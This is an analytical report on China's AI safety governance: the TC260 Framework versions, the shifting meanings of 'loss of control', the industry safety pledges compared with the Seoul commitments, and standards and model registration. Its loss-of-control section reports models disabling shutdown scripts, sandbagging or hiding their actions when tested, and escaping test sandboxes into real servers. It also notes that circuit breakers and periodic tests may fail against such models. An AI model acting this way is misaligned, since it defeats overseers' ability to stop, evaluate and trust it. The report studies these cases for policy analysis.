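Agents take up more space than any other topic in version 3.0 of the Framework. In the Chinese text, the appendix on agents is about nine pages long, the same as all the guidelines together and longer than the six pages of technical countermeasures. The entire class of derivative risks, which includes AI escaping human control, takes up about two pages.

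The Framework gives political content much less space than its importance to the Party would suggest. Version 1.0 has an entry on "information and content safety", which mentions threats to "ideological security", and another on cognitive warfare. Among the inherent risks in version 3.0, illegal output appears only as a result of other faults, either unsuitable training data or an attacker's instructions getting past the model's guardrails.

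The binding rules have a different emphasis. Sheehan and Singer identify control of politically sensitive content as their main driver so far, with privacy, discrimination and effects on jobs secondary, and expect this to continue. Labelling fits this pattern. In 1.0, TC260 warned that people may mistake unlabelled AI output for something else, and the labelling standards are now binding, while the mandatory standard for agents was still only planned in mid-2026.

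Page counts are therefore a poor guide to what companies have to do. TC260 probably wrote so much about agents because they were new and few rules covered them, whereas companies already had rules on content. Even a rule in force may have limited effect. SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard on the safety of generative AI services, took effect on 1 November 2025. The introduction to the English translation published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology questions whether authorities can enforce the standard's stricter measures, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release models.

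### Chinese engineers or foreign governments?

Analysts disagree about whether the Framework is mainly for foreign or Chinese readers. Sheehan and Singer explain that the document is primarily diplomacy if TC260 writes mainly for foreigners, but that its list of risks is more likely to reflect what officials and their advisers really think, and to lead to rules, if the main audience is Chinese.

Chinese media have often presented the Framework as an international document. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025), published in the official Science and Technology Daily, described version 2.0 as a guideline for working with other countries. An expert quoted in China Daily said that 2.0 brought China closer to international norms and offered "a China solution to global AI governance". After 3.0 was released, Li told state television that China's approach stressed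 helping developing countries build up their AI and gave the world a practical reference.

Some of the text supports this reading. Geopolitechs notes that 2.0 calls for work on global rules through the UN, the G20, BRICS and other bodies, and sees a shift from a domestic focus to an international presence. In 3.0, TC260 added the World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform for such work. The general principles of 1.0 included safeguarding China's "national sovereignty, security and development interests", a line that foreign governments might have disliked. The matching passage in 3.0 omits it and calls for shared norms on catastrophic AI risks.

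Sheehan and Singer judge 2.0 to be mainly a domestic document. They point out that China presented a separate text for diplomats at the UN that month, the "AI+ International Cooperation Initiative", which encouraged other countries to spread AI through their economies as China was doing. They compare the Framework to the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards institute NIST, which is also voluntary, but expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster.

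Version 3.0 strengthens their case. TC260 again released it at the opening of China's own cybersecurity week, this time in Jinan. Most of the new material, such as the entries on an agent's memory and on warehouse robots, is of little use to a diplomat, but a Chinese company that sells agents can use it to design products or prepare for a regulator's questions. The calls for global cooperation are mostly in the principles and in one part of the chapter on governance measures. A company that repeats those passages may be addressing foreign customers or governments, as TC260 does there. The risk entries are written for companies' engineers, and a company that adopts them is using them for that purpose.

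## Loss of control in the state's texts

Foreign readers of the Framework have paid particular attention to the risk of AI escaping human control. TC260 gave this risk one sentence in 2024, but in 2026 it covered the risk in the preface, a principle, several risk entries and a boxed text with examples. By then other state bodies were also using the word *shikong* (失控, "loss of control"), sometimes for a different danger.

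### Three meanings of *shikong*

Suppose a delivery company uses an AI agent to plan its drivers' routes. A Chinese newspaper could use *shikong* for any of these events:

- The model acts against its operators. A manager tells the agent to stop for the night, and it disables the shutdown command so that it can finish the next day's routes.
- The product fails. A software fault sends forty vans to the same street, but the agent isn't resisting anyone and the manager can switch it off.
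- The state loses its hold on the technology. Someone downloads the agent's model, removes the safety features and passes copies around. The copies do what their new owners want, but regulators can't trace or recall them.

The remedies have little in common. Engineers find most faults by testing the product, and regulators can keep better track of models by registering them, but neither step helps much against a model that behaves well only during tests.

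In *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), published by CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, the military law scholar Li Qiang reports that Chinese literature does not define "loss of control" for AI. He proposes defining an AI system as out of control if it does not run according to the goals people intended, or if people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. Because either condition is enough, the definition covers both the van fault and the agent that resists shutdown, and arguably the stray copies too.

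Li also borrows two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it funds, trains or equips the group and helps to organise or plan its operations. It has "effective control" of an act only if it ordered that act. If the delivery company's agent cancels an order without being told to, the company still has overall control of the agent but lacked effective control of the cancellation. Under the effective control test, almost every agent is partly out of control, because companies use agents to avoid having to order each step.

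### The 2024 sentence

The last of the 26 risks in version 1.0 is headed "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". The risk, in TC260's English translation, is that AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware, seek external power and attempt "to seize control from humans".

The Chinese text is more cautious than the official English, which has "there is a risk". The Reuters report *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), which The Straits Times published, translates the Chinese as saying only that such a future "could not be ruled out". TC260 also proposed little to address the danger. It listed the entry under ethical risks, and its first measure for those was to filter training data and check outputs, which may reduce discrimination but wouldn't stop an AI that was copying itself to other computers.

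Elsewhere in version 1.0, TC260 used "loss of control" in an ordinary engineering sense, for product failures that don't involve an AI seeking power. It warned that improper use or outside attacks could make systems in areas such as finance, energy and traffic slow down, stop or go out of control.

### The 2025 principle

In version 2.0 the committee moved the scenario to the new class of derivative risks and added a trigger for it, a sudden "leap" (跃迁) in AI's intelligence beyond what people expected. The heading refers to an awakening of "self-awareness". The Chinese text also puts that term in quotation marks, perhaps because the drafters doubted that a machine could have it.

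The Chinese text kept the hedge (不排除), which *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, a China Daily article (Jiang, 2025), translated as "it cannot be excluded". In the stronger English version that Tsinghua CISS quotes, the leap would enable AI to gather resources, copy itself and become self-aware, which "could drive" it to seek power. The Chinese lists these events in sequence without explaining how one leads to the next, so English readers get a more developed theory than the drafters wrote.

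The bigger change was a new governance principle, "trustworthy application and preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控). TC260 wanted to "strictly prevent" (严防) loss of control that threatens humanity's survival and development, and to keep AI always under human control. The means included technical protection and value alignment, which is making AI act in line with human values. An appendix on trustworthy AI added that humans should have ultimate control, with a person making the final decision and circuit breakers that cut systems off when something goes badly wrong.

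A circuit breaker is suited to handling malfunctions. If an agent mistakenly sends forty vans to one street, the breaker stops it and a dispatcher takes over. The breaker can stop a model that acts against its operators only if the model can't tamper with the breaker.

TC260 also asked developers to test regularly whether a model might pose a risk of loss of control, and called for a shared understanding of how to respond jointly to such risks. The 2025 paper *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* cites this call as a sign that the committee acknowledges the danger of an AI that evades its creators and amasses power. The call is weaker evidence of this than it seems, because the first measure under it is to control the final uses of AI in fields such as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, so that people do not misuse it. Such misuse can happen even when the AI does exactly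 what its user asks.

The risk entry on extremists who get weapons knowledge from AI also uses *shikong* in its Chinese title (核生化导武器知识、能力失控, "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons"). Here the term refers to a state losing control of a dangerous technology, even though every model involved did what its user asked.

### Version 3.0: behaviour in place of self-awareness

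In 2026 TC260 kept the principle's title but rewrote the text under it. The committee removed value alignment and the promise to prevent loss of control that threatens human survival. It now names AI agents' behaviour getting out of control as the main concern, and follows this with the sentence from Xi's keynote. Under another principle, TC260 now lists risks to human survival, along with risks to national security and the public interest, as grounds for prompt action. Human survival was not on that list in version 1.0.

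A new entry, "behaviour departs from expectations" (行为偏离预期), describes the problem in technical terms. To complete a task, a model may break rules, obtain system permissions and external resources without authorisation, and bypass safety protections. It may also deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse users' instructions.

In 2024 and 2025, TC260 described acquiring external resources as something a future AI might do while seeking power. It now also lists this as an inherent risk that can arise from the model's task, without any self-awareness. For example, an agent that has to cut a company's computing costs might give itself administrator rights simply because that is the quickest way to do it.

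The first boxed text in version 3.0 gives examples, which TC260 attributes to industry reports. Some models refused to shut down, and altered or disabled the shutdown script to keep working. Others recognised that they were being tested, then performed worse on purpose or concealed what they had done to get a better assessment. Some also broke out of a test environment and into real systems to raise their scores.

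These examples cast doubt on the 2025 remedies. A circuit breaker may not stop a model that can rewrite its own shutdown script, and regular tests for loss of control reveal little about a model that hides its abilities. TC260 acknowledges in the box that such behaviour creates new challenges for controlling and interrupting AI and for the validity of safety tests.

In the preface, TC260 writes that AI "has already shown" (已显现出) a self-accelerating trend in which models optimise themselves and improve recursively, so that each improvement helps to produce the next. The committee leaves open whether the speed and direction of progress could then go beyond what people can foresee and control, and asks for "attention and vigilance". It is more certain of the trend than it was of the 2024 scenario, which it said only that it could not rule out, but it is no more certain of the outcome.

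### Which danger each passage describes

| Text | Passage | Danger it best fits |
|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0, 2024 | AI seizes control from humans | Model acts against people |
| Framework 1.0, 2024 | Systems in finance, energy or traffic go out of control | Product fails |
| Framework 2.0, 2025 | Principle on preventing loss of control | Model acts against people |
| Framework 2.0, 2025 | Weapons knowledge gets out of control | State loses its hold |
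| CAC guidelines on agents, May 2026 | "Operational loss of control" | Product fails |
| Xi's keynote, July 2026 | AI "always under human control" | Unclear |
| Framework 3.0, 2026 | Behaviour departs from expectations | Model acts against its operators |
| Framework 3.0, 2026 | Agents' behaviour gets out of control | Product fails, or model acts against its operators |
| Framework 3.0, 2026 | A single robot gets out of control | Product fails |
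| Framework 3.0, 2026 | Self-accelerating improvement | Technology outpaces people in general |

Some of these texts are hard to classify. The guidelines on agents that the CAC issued jointly with other bodies list "operational loss of control" beside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times. Given the rest of the list, the phrase probably means that an agent breaks down or that an attacker takes it over. But the guidelines also give users the final say over an agent's autonomous decisions and require developers to improve at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. Those provisions would also help against a model that acts against its operators.

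Xi's phrase "always under human control" may be as much about official supervision as about rogue models, because it comes after laws, monitoring and the prevention of malicious use in his sentence. In a commentary on the day of the speech, Xinhua repeated most of the sentence but replaced its ending with "safe and controllable" (安全可控), a stock phrase officials have used for years. If Xinhua's writers consider the two phrases equivalent, Xi's wording is a weaker statement about AI escaping its operators than many foreign readers assume.

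TC260 also describes the state losing control of AI without using the word *shikong*. In version 3.0 it warns that people may remove, weaken or bypass the safety mechanisms of open-weight models, and that nobody can update or repair every copy. A search for *shikong* would return the warehouse robot example but miss this passage.

### The *Qiushi* article of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi* (求是, "Seeking Truth"), the Party's theory journal, published an article warning of an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发). *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post that collects reactions from China and abroad, reports that the article warned AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The *Qiushi* article did not call for slower development.

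Readers disagree about how much the language in the journal means. Matt Sheehan, one of the two Carnegie analysts who wrote about Framework 2.0, calls it the strongest language on existential risk, meaning danger to humanity's survival, in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs notes that others may take it as the journal's own view and see no shift in policy.

They also differ on the key term, 智能爆发. In English, an "intelligence explosion" is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems at an ever faster rate. Some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 more loosely, as a "burst" of intelligence, and the usual Chinese for the technical term is 智能爆炸. But the warning about AI's goals makes the technical sense more likely, as does TC260's writing about recursive improvement only two months earlier.

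The journal and its sister outlets had published quite different articles that year. In May, Yu Xiaohui (2026), the president of CAICT, began a *Qiushi* article, *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, with Xi's view that faster AI development is a strategic question for China. In June, the theory magazine *Hongqi Wengao* (红旗文稿) published *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* by Yang Jianlei (2026), who called AI a tool of production with no independent consciousness, value judgement or moral responsibility. Yang warned that panic about machines replacing people, like blind faith in algorithms, could lead to strategic misjudgement.

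A month later *Qiushi*'s website published a more serious article on loss of control. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame for AI possibly getting out of control?") (Zhong Yan, 2026) describes two OpenAI models that had escaped from a cybersecurity test. The researchers had relaxed the models' safety restrictions but barred them from direct internet access. The models found a vulnerability, got online, worked out that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face might hold the test materials, and broke into its servers. Zhong compares them to a candidate who climbs out of the exam hall to search the teacher's drawers for the answers.

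Zhong concludes that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk. He cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the chance of AI getting completely out of control at 10 to 20 percent, and Yann LeCun, who thinks people project their own behaviour onto machines. In Zhong's account, the AI pursues its goal without malice, through hundreds or thousands of small operations that can combine into a route no designer imagined.

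Yang and Zhong disagree less than they seem to, because a model can break into a server without being conscious. TC260's entry on unexpected behaviour likewise doesn't depend on self-awareness. A Party writer can therefore hold that AI is only a tool and still worry that it will get out of control. Zhong had also written that AI might escape human control and threaten human survival, but only as Elon Musk's view. In November *Qiushi* gave such a warning itself.

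One article may not show a change of policy. If the leadership had adopted the warning, officials and other Party media would normally repeat its wording, as Zhong and TC260 both did with Xi's sentence from the keynote. The editors may instead have wanted to prepare readers for an agreement on AI with Donald Trump. The article appeared three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen, and Trump said afterwards that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. This remains a guess, because China's own record of the meeting is short and adds little detail.

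### Concern, diplomacy or precaution

Several foreign observers read the official wording as a sign of real concern. Reuters concluded that the Chinese authorities regard AI escaping human oversight as "serious enough to plan for". ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* argues that Xi's keynote raised technical AI safety to the top of the policy agenda. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) lists Xi's remark on preventing loss of control among signs that China wants to cooperate on the problem. MIRI, a US research institute, campaigns for an international halt to the race towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), so it has a reason to look for willing partners.

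Texts written for Chinese readers are better evidence than speeches to foreign guests. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote on the CAC's website that the aim of version 2.0 had moved from only preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, which included protecting humanity's long-term survival. Because he was explaining an official text on an official site, he could hardly play it down. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry", went further than any official text. In this interview from early 2026, the AI researcher Zeng Yi spoke to a People's Daily commentator about superintelligence after scientists abroad had called for a temporary ban on developing it. State media were evidently willing to publish the case for caution, though under Zeng's name.

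The diplomatic reading also has support, since warnings about control can clearly serve as arguments against the United States. Hong Yanqing, a law professor who commented on version 2.0, said that China must guard against runaway AI that threatens human survival. But he also saw a Chinese solution for global AI governance in the document and took some of its measures as proof of China's openness, as Jiang reports. Zhong used the OpenAI incident to argue that light American regulation lets AI "derail", and ended by opposing countries that stretch the idea of national security. When the American company Anthropic called for slower AI development, the state newspaper Global Times attacked the idea as a "Cold War" tactic, according to a headline in The Straits Times.

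In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got round the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, which made it harder to blame American regulation. A month later TC260 wrote about models that break out of tests and did not blame any country, although it complained about "certain countries" and their export controls in the same document's entry on supply chains. If the committee had meant the passage on model behaviour mainly for use against other countries in diplomacy, it would probably have blamed them there too.

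Other analysts see the state's attention to loss of control as precaution. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, and Geopolitechs calls AI with self-awareness beyond human control an "extreme" scenario. According to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China, a CAICT report prioritized risks by the severity of harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It rated self-awareness and loss of control in highly general AI "medium-low priority" because the harm, though very severe, is unlikely in the near term. CAICT still wanted long-term monitoring.

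CAICT's example of self-awareness was AI agents talking to each other in a non-human language. This is weak evidence, since machines may use such a language simply because it is faster. The behaviour in TC260's first box is more worrying, whether or not AI is conscious. CAICT gives high priority to risks that are severe, likely and already present in current systems. By that method, an agent that breaks out of a test and into someone else's servers should rank well above "medium-low", while the ranking of an AI takeover of humanity would not change.

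## The industry's voluntary safety commitments, compared line by line

In December 2024, 17 companies signed the Safety Commitments, six pledges about how they develop and deploy AI. CAICT writes in its January 2026 report that it drafted the text, so the official phrases in the pledges probably came from its staff, though the companies may have suggested changes.

### Six pledges and 17 companies

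In the English version of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), the companies promise the following:

1. **Teams and risk management.** Put someone in charge of AI safety, set up a specialist team, define "realistic safety risk baselines" and take suitable precautions with open-source releases.
2. **Testing.** Have experts attack each model to find its faults (red-teaming) before releasing or updating it.
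3. **Data.** Watch for training data that someone has deliberately corrupted, encrypt operational data and stop models from leaking users' private information.
4. **Infrastructure.** Monitor hardware and software, simulate break-ins and prepare a response to incidents.
5. **Transparency.** Publish safety measures, and tell the public what a model can do, where it is suitable and what its limits are.
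6. **Frontier research.** Study risks in new applications, including "uncontrollable elements" in agents and embodied AI, and share the findings.

The translation uses the companies' registered names, some rendered literally, so DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest" and MiniMax as "Shanghai Xiyu". Under their usual names, the signatories include the technology groups Alibaba, Ant, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine. DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI are younger companies that build large language models. SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and 4Paradigm are older AI specialists. The other three are the security company 360, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary.

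Moonshot AI and the model developer StepFun did not sign. ByteDance appears only through Volcano Engine, so it is unclear whether the pledges cover the rest of the group. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that five more companies had joined by July 2025: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms supplier ZTE.

A missing signature is weak evidence that a company doesn't care about safety. That same month, StepFun's co-founder Zhu Yibo signed the "Shanghai Consensus", in which Chinese and foreign scientists went further than any of the six pledges by calling for verifiable red lines on AI behaviour.

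AIIA cannot punish a company that breaks its commitments, but companies still have reasons to sign. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, points out that the industry ministry's backing gives the pledges weight. He adds that an earlier AIIA pledge and related recommendations, from 2019 and 2020, formed a basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies that know this history may treat the Safety Commitments as a sign of future regulation.

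### Party phrases around foreign practices

In May 2024, seven months before the Chinese pledges, 16 companies from around the world agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The table compares the Chinese pledges with those commitments and with earlier state documents.

| Chinese pledges, December 2024 | State or Party parallel | Seoul parallel | Likely origin |
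|---|---|---|---|
| "Unpredictable risks and complicated challenges" | Same English words in the Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | None | State |
| "High-level safety" supports "high-quality development" | Standard Party pairing | None | State |
| "People-centered", "AI for good" | Both in the 2023 Initiative | None | State |
| Safety leader and specialist team | General calls for developers to take responsibility | Assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Seoul, or ordinary company practice |
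| Red-teaming before release | The 2023 Initiative calls for testing by risk level | Internal and external red-teaming | Seoul |
| Keep private data out of "unauthorized outputs" | Framework 1.0 has a similar measure | None; Seoul protects unreleased model weights | State |
| Disclose capabilities, fields of use and limits | Framework 1.0 asks service providers for much the same | Report capabilities, limits and suitable uses | Either |
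| Research risks, then use AI on society's challenges | No close match | Same two items in the same order | Seoul, or an older American text |
| "Safety risk baselines" | No close match | Thresholds for intolerable risk | Unclear |
| No promise to halt development | No such duty in Framework 1.0 | Do not develop or deploy if risks stay too high | |

Most of the official phrases are in the preface, and their English wording is sometimes more revealing than the Chinese. The revised Chinese preface of 2025 mentions 难以预知的各种风险挑战, "all kinds of risks and challenges that are hard to foresee". Both English versions also describe the challenges as complicated or complex, but the Chinese has no word for either. The first translator probably took the fuller phrase from the official English of the 2023 Initiative. "AI for good" is less distinctive, because a UN agency holds an annual summit with that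 name.

The sixth pledge is the best evidence of borrowing from abroad. In it, the companies promise to research the risks of new applications and to build AI that helps with society's "most pressing challenges". The second of these promises has little to do with safety, so a drafter working from scratch would be unlikely to include it. The Seoul list of good practices ends with the same two items in the same order. That list closely follows one that seven American companies agreed with the White House in July 2023, and CAICT's staff could have worked from either.

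They also added "AI for good" to the borrowed sentence, which supports Singer's account. He thinks the similar and sometimes identical wording shows that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese pledges. In his view, China often prepares to join an international effort by launching a domestic one in "Party-speak", because a policy idea lasts longer in China if it has traceable Chinese roots. His earlier example is the 2023 Initiative, which China launched two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from Britain's AI safety summit.

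Some of the shared terms refer to different work. The Seoul companies promised to red-team their models for "severe and novel threats". The Chinese pledge prioritizes testing a model's understanding, reasoning and decisions, and its performance in fields such as education, health care and law. The Chinese tests would obviously cover a chatbot that misreads a loan contract, and the Seoul tests a model that can plan an attack on a power grid, but the Chinese wording allows a company to test for both.

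Singer also finds that the Chinese text has fuller requirements on data and infrastructure than the Seoul commitments, and a line on open-source releases that they lack. That line makes sense for companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish many of their models.

### No threshold for stopping

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable, check how close each model comes to them, and decide in advance what to do if a model crossed one. In the extreme, they would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all". The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, highlighted that companies from China and the United Arab Emirates were among the signatories.

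The Chinese pledges contain only the "baselines". Under the 2025 Chinese text, these baselines should "fit actual needs" (符合实际需求), and each company decides what those needs are. Neither version specifies what a company should do when a model fails to meet its baseline.

Suppose a company discovers a week before launch that its new model can guide a beginner through an attack on a city's water supply, and that no filter reliably prevents this. A Seoul signatory with a threshold for such help would have to hold the model back. A company that had signed only the Chinese pledges would need a process for dealing with the risk, and should tell the public about it. But it could still launch on schedule and argue that it had kept its word by testing the model and taking the measures it considered appropriate.

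CAICT's staff knew that companies elsewhere had gone further. When they asked the signatories in early 2025 to report on their progress, they referred to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Concordia AI. Both documents link a model's dangerous abilities to the precautions it needs.

Singer suggests an economic reason for the omission. The government wanted AI to boost growth, and after its crackdown on technology companies during the pandemic it did not want to appear to overregulate. Red lines might have seemed too restrictive.

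The mix of signatories may also have influenced the choice. The Seoul commitments apply only to the most advanced general-purpose models, while the Chinese signatories include telecoms operators and a security company, for which a threshold on weapons knowledge may have seemed irrelevant. CAICT has not explained the choice, and both reasons could be right.

CAICT has since moved closer to the Seoul approach in its advice, though not in the pledges. In its January 2026 report, it recommends that companies set criteria for frontier risks and use them to decide how much risk to accept and how to develop their business. It gives the example of OpenAI, which it says deploys only models rated medium risk or lower. However, its summary of the Seoul commitments in the same report mentions responsible development and testing before release but leaves out the thresholds.

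### The Chinese companies that signed in Seoul

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 Seoul signatories. Singer reports that the organisers had approached others before the summit. MLex (2025) reported that MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, along with the American companies Nvidia and Magic AI. By then all three Chinese signatories had also signed the domestic pledges. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had still not signed the Seoul text in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025).

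The signatories were supposed to publish a safety framework that included their thresholds by the Paris summit in February 2025. MiniMax and 01.AI joined three days before the summit began, so they could hardly have met the deadline unless they had already written a framework. Nine months later, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that none of the three Chinese companies had published one.

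The Future of Life Institute's table, by contrast, lists Zhipu's framework as published, with implementation in progress. But the institute's companion table, *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), names the frameworks of five American companies and none for Zhipu. Some of the first table's ratings rely on companies' answers to a survey, which might explain the difference. Without a named document to check, the first table's entry is weak evidence that Zhipu kept its promise.

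Five of the other 17 Seoul signatories had not published a framework either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published ones against 65 criteria and gave them low marks. The wording was often so vague that readers could not predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it had kept its commitments. Publishing a framework therefore does not guarantee that a company will stop at a threshold, but it at least gives outsiders written commitments to hold the company to.

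### The revision of July 2025

The revised version came out at WAIC on 26 July 2025 as the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). The first five pledges kept their content. The changes are in the sixth pledge and a new seventh:

| | December 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth pledge: risks | Bias, discrimination or "uncontrollable elements" in new applications | Misuse of AI in "frontier fields" and "high-risk scenarios" |
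| Sixth pledge: technologies named | Agents and embodied AI | None |
| Seventh pledge | None | International cooperation, public education and skills training |

The phrase "uncontrollable elements" was already a weak reference to loss of control. It came after bias and discrimination in a list of things to study, so it could mean either a warehouse robot that drops boxes or an agent that resists shutdown. But it was the only wording in the pledges that could cover an AI acting against its operators, and it disappeared when Chinese companies were starting to sell many more agents.

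CAICT may have changed the wording because it had become more worried about misuse. At the session where the new version came out, CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The new line on "high-risk scenarios" fits that warning, although it does not name any weapons. CAICT may also have preferred a general term such as "frontier fields" to a list of technologies that would soon need updating. Concordia AI notes that the new wording is broader but leaves the frontier risks undefined.

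The change is hard to explain as obedience to a new official line against discussing loss of control. On the same day, Premier Li Qiang told the conference that humans should always control AI. Zheng Nanning, the computer scientist who had briefed the Politburo in April, also spoke there and warned that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond what people can predict and control.

Two months later, TC260 made preventing loss of control a principle of Framework 2.0. The companies' pledges had just lost their only phrase on the subject, so CAICT was not following TC260's latest thinking on this point. The Action Plan of 26 July also left out human control, but there is no evidence that its drafters coordinated with CAICT.

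The seventh pledge is much closer to the diplomatic texts released that day. Under it, companies should share "best practices" in managing risk, as the Action Plan asks countries to do, and help close the "intelligence divide" (智能鸿沟) between those with AI and those without it. Closing that divide was also one of the three aims of the global AI organisation that Li proposed at the opening ceremony.

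AI Frontiers describes CnAISDA as designed mainly to speak for China in international discussions, which would explain why CnAISDA wanted such a pledge. The English translation addresses foreigners more directly than the Chinese original. The Chinese preface calls self-discipline a key to winning "the trust of society" (社会信任), while the English version refers to the trust of "the international community".

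### Disclosures and follow-through

CAICT asked the signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the pledges, including how they organised their safety teams and which data they used for safety tests. Eighteen companies made disclosures in July, according to CAICT's January 2026 report, which doesn't name them. CAICT and AIIA then summarised 43 practices on a website, arranged under the six original pledges. The practices cover areas such as team structures, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response.

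Concordia AI found the summaries "relatively generic", with little detail about what any particular company does. A useful disclosure would let readers check a claim or compare companies. "We red-team our models before release" is too generic for either. If a company instead reported that testers had attacked a named model 5,000 times and succeeded 200 times, and that it had delayed the launch by two weeks to fix the faults, outsiders could ask for the records or test the model themselves.

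CAICT's January report has more specific examples from several signatories, though it doesn't present them as part of the disclosures. China Mobile issued an internal guide to AI risks in its infrastructure and services, which fits the first pledge. Tencent built a tool that checks 30 kinds of AI component for known weaknesses, and iFlytek tests its training platform and administration pages for flaws that would let intruders in. Both fit the fourth pledge. The report thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and China Mobile for their help, so some of these accounts may come from the companies themselves. Most of the measures are ordinary cybersecurity applied to AI, and none of these three would show whether a model deceives its testers.

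AI Frontiers criticises the follow-through because DeepSeek and other important companies were missing from the "second round" of commitments in July 2025, and because none of the Chinese companies that signed commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them.

The first criticism may rest on a misunderstanding. The July text presents CnAISDA's members, which are universities, laboratories and research institutes, as its initiators, and it has no list of companies. The 22 signatories that CAICT counted in January 2026 were those of the December 2024 text, which DeepSeek had signed. DeepSeek's absence from the second round may therefore mean only that companies had nothing new to sign.

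A defender of the pledges can also point out that 18 companies reported on their work within seven months of the first signing, although no law required it. This is reasonable evidence that the companies didn't forget the pledges after signing them. But it doesn't address Concordia AI's complaint about the content, and it has no bearing on the more demanding Seoul promises, which the Chinese signatories made separately.

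The commitments had 22 signatories in January 2026, the same number as in July 2025. At the July launch, CAICT said it would advance the pledges through more disclosures and testing. Six months later, it still described testing as a future step, which could use outside partners or controlled trials to verify companies' disclosures. It already runs a safety benchmark with more than a million test items and over 20 attack methods, so it has some of the means to begin. But CAICT reports that the industry has not agreed on test methods, data or measures. Until it does, two companies could each publish a good safety score, and readers could not tell from the scores which model was safer.

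## Standards, model registration and company reports

CAICT's safety tests are voluntary, but the CAC can require companies to take its own. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a safety assessment before it offers the public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion. TC260 writes the standards for that assessment and also wrote the Framework, so staff at a company that ignores the Framework will still encounter the committee's vocabulary in documents they need for their work.

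Companies may also have a commercial reason to adopt the recommendations in Framework 3.0. In the interview that China Daily translated, the law scholar Wen Yuheng said that doing so would help them win users' trust.

### From the Framework to standards

TC260 produces mandatory and recommended national standards, technical documents that may later become standards, and practice guides. In January 2025 it published a draft plan for all of these, the AI Safety Standards System, and asked for comments by 21 February. SESEC (2025) reports that an annex matched the risk groups in Framework 1.0 to particular standards. MLex's *China releases draft AI security-standards framework for public consultation* (2025) lists the plan's main parts, including safety management, key technologies, and testing and evaluation.

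The committee had started this work before it wrote the Framework. By January 2025 it had published 12 recommended standards, one technical document and three practice guides on AI safety, and was working on eight more texts, only one of them a mandatory standard. The annex therefore linked some existing documents to a newer list of risks. A company that quotes one of the older documents isn't repeating the Framework, even if the annex links the two.

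Risk grading is a clearer case of an idea that began in the Framework and became a standard. In January 2026, four months after version 2.0 came out, TC260 told organisations in its draft general guide on the safe use of AI to grade their systems on the five levels, and referred them to a national standard that did not yet exist. *Security Classification and Grading Methods for Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Mok, 2026) dates the draft standard to 15 July 2026, ten months after version 2.0.

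Under the draft guide, each company involved in building or running a system should also have a safety "maturity" level at least as high as the system's risk grade. If the hospital triage assistant from the earlier example is in the third of the five risk grades, both its maker and the hospital need at least the third maturity level. If the maker has reached only the second, it would have to improve or the hospital should switch to another maker.

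The guide also tells organisations to begin by identifying the Framework's three categories of risk (inherent, application and derivative), and a note refers them to Framework 2.0. It takes its definitions of "agent", "adversarial attack" and "data poisoning" from Framework 2.0 as well. A company that follows the guide could therefore use all three categories in its risk assessment without anyone there having read the Framework.

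### What a company needs to register a model

The CAC's Interim Measures for generative AI of August 2023 legally require registration and a safety assessment for models that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. A company that offers its own model files it with the national CAC (备案, "filing"), while a company whose product calls a model already on file registers the product with a local office (登记, "registration").

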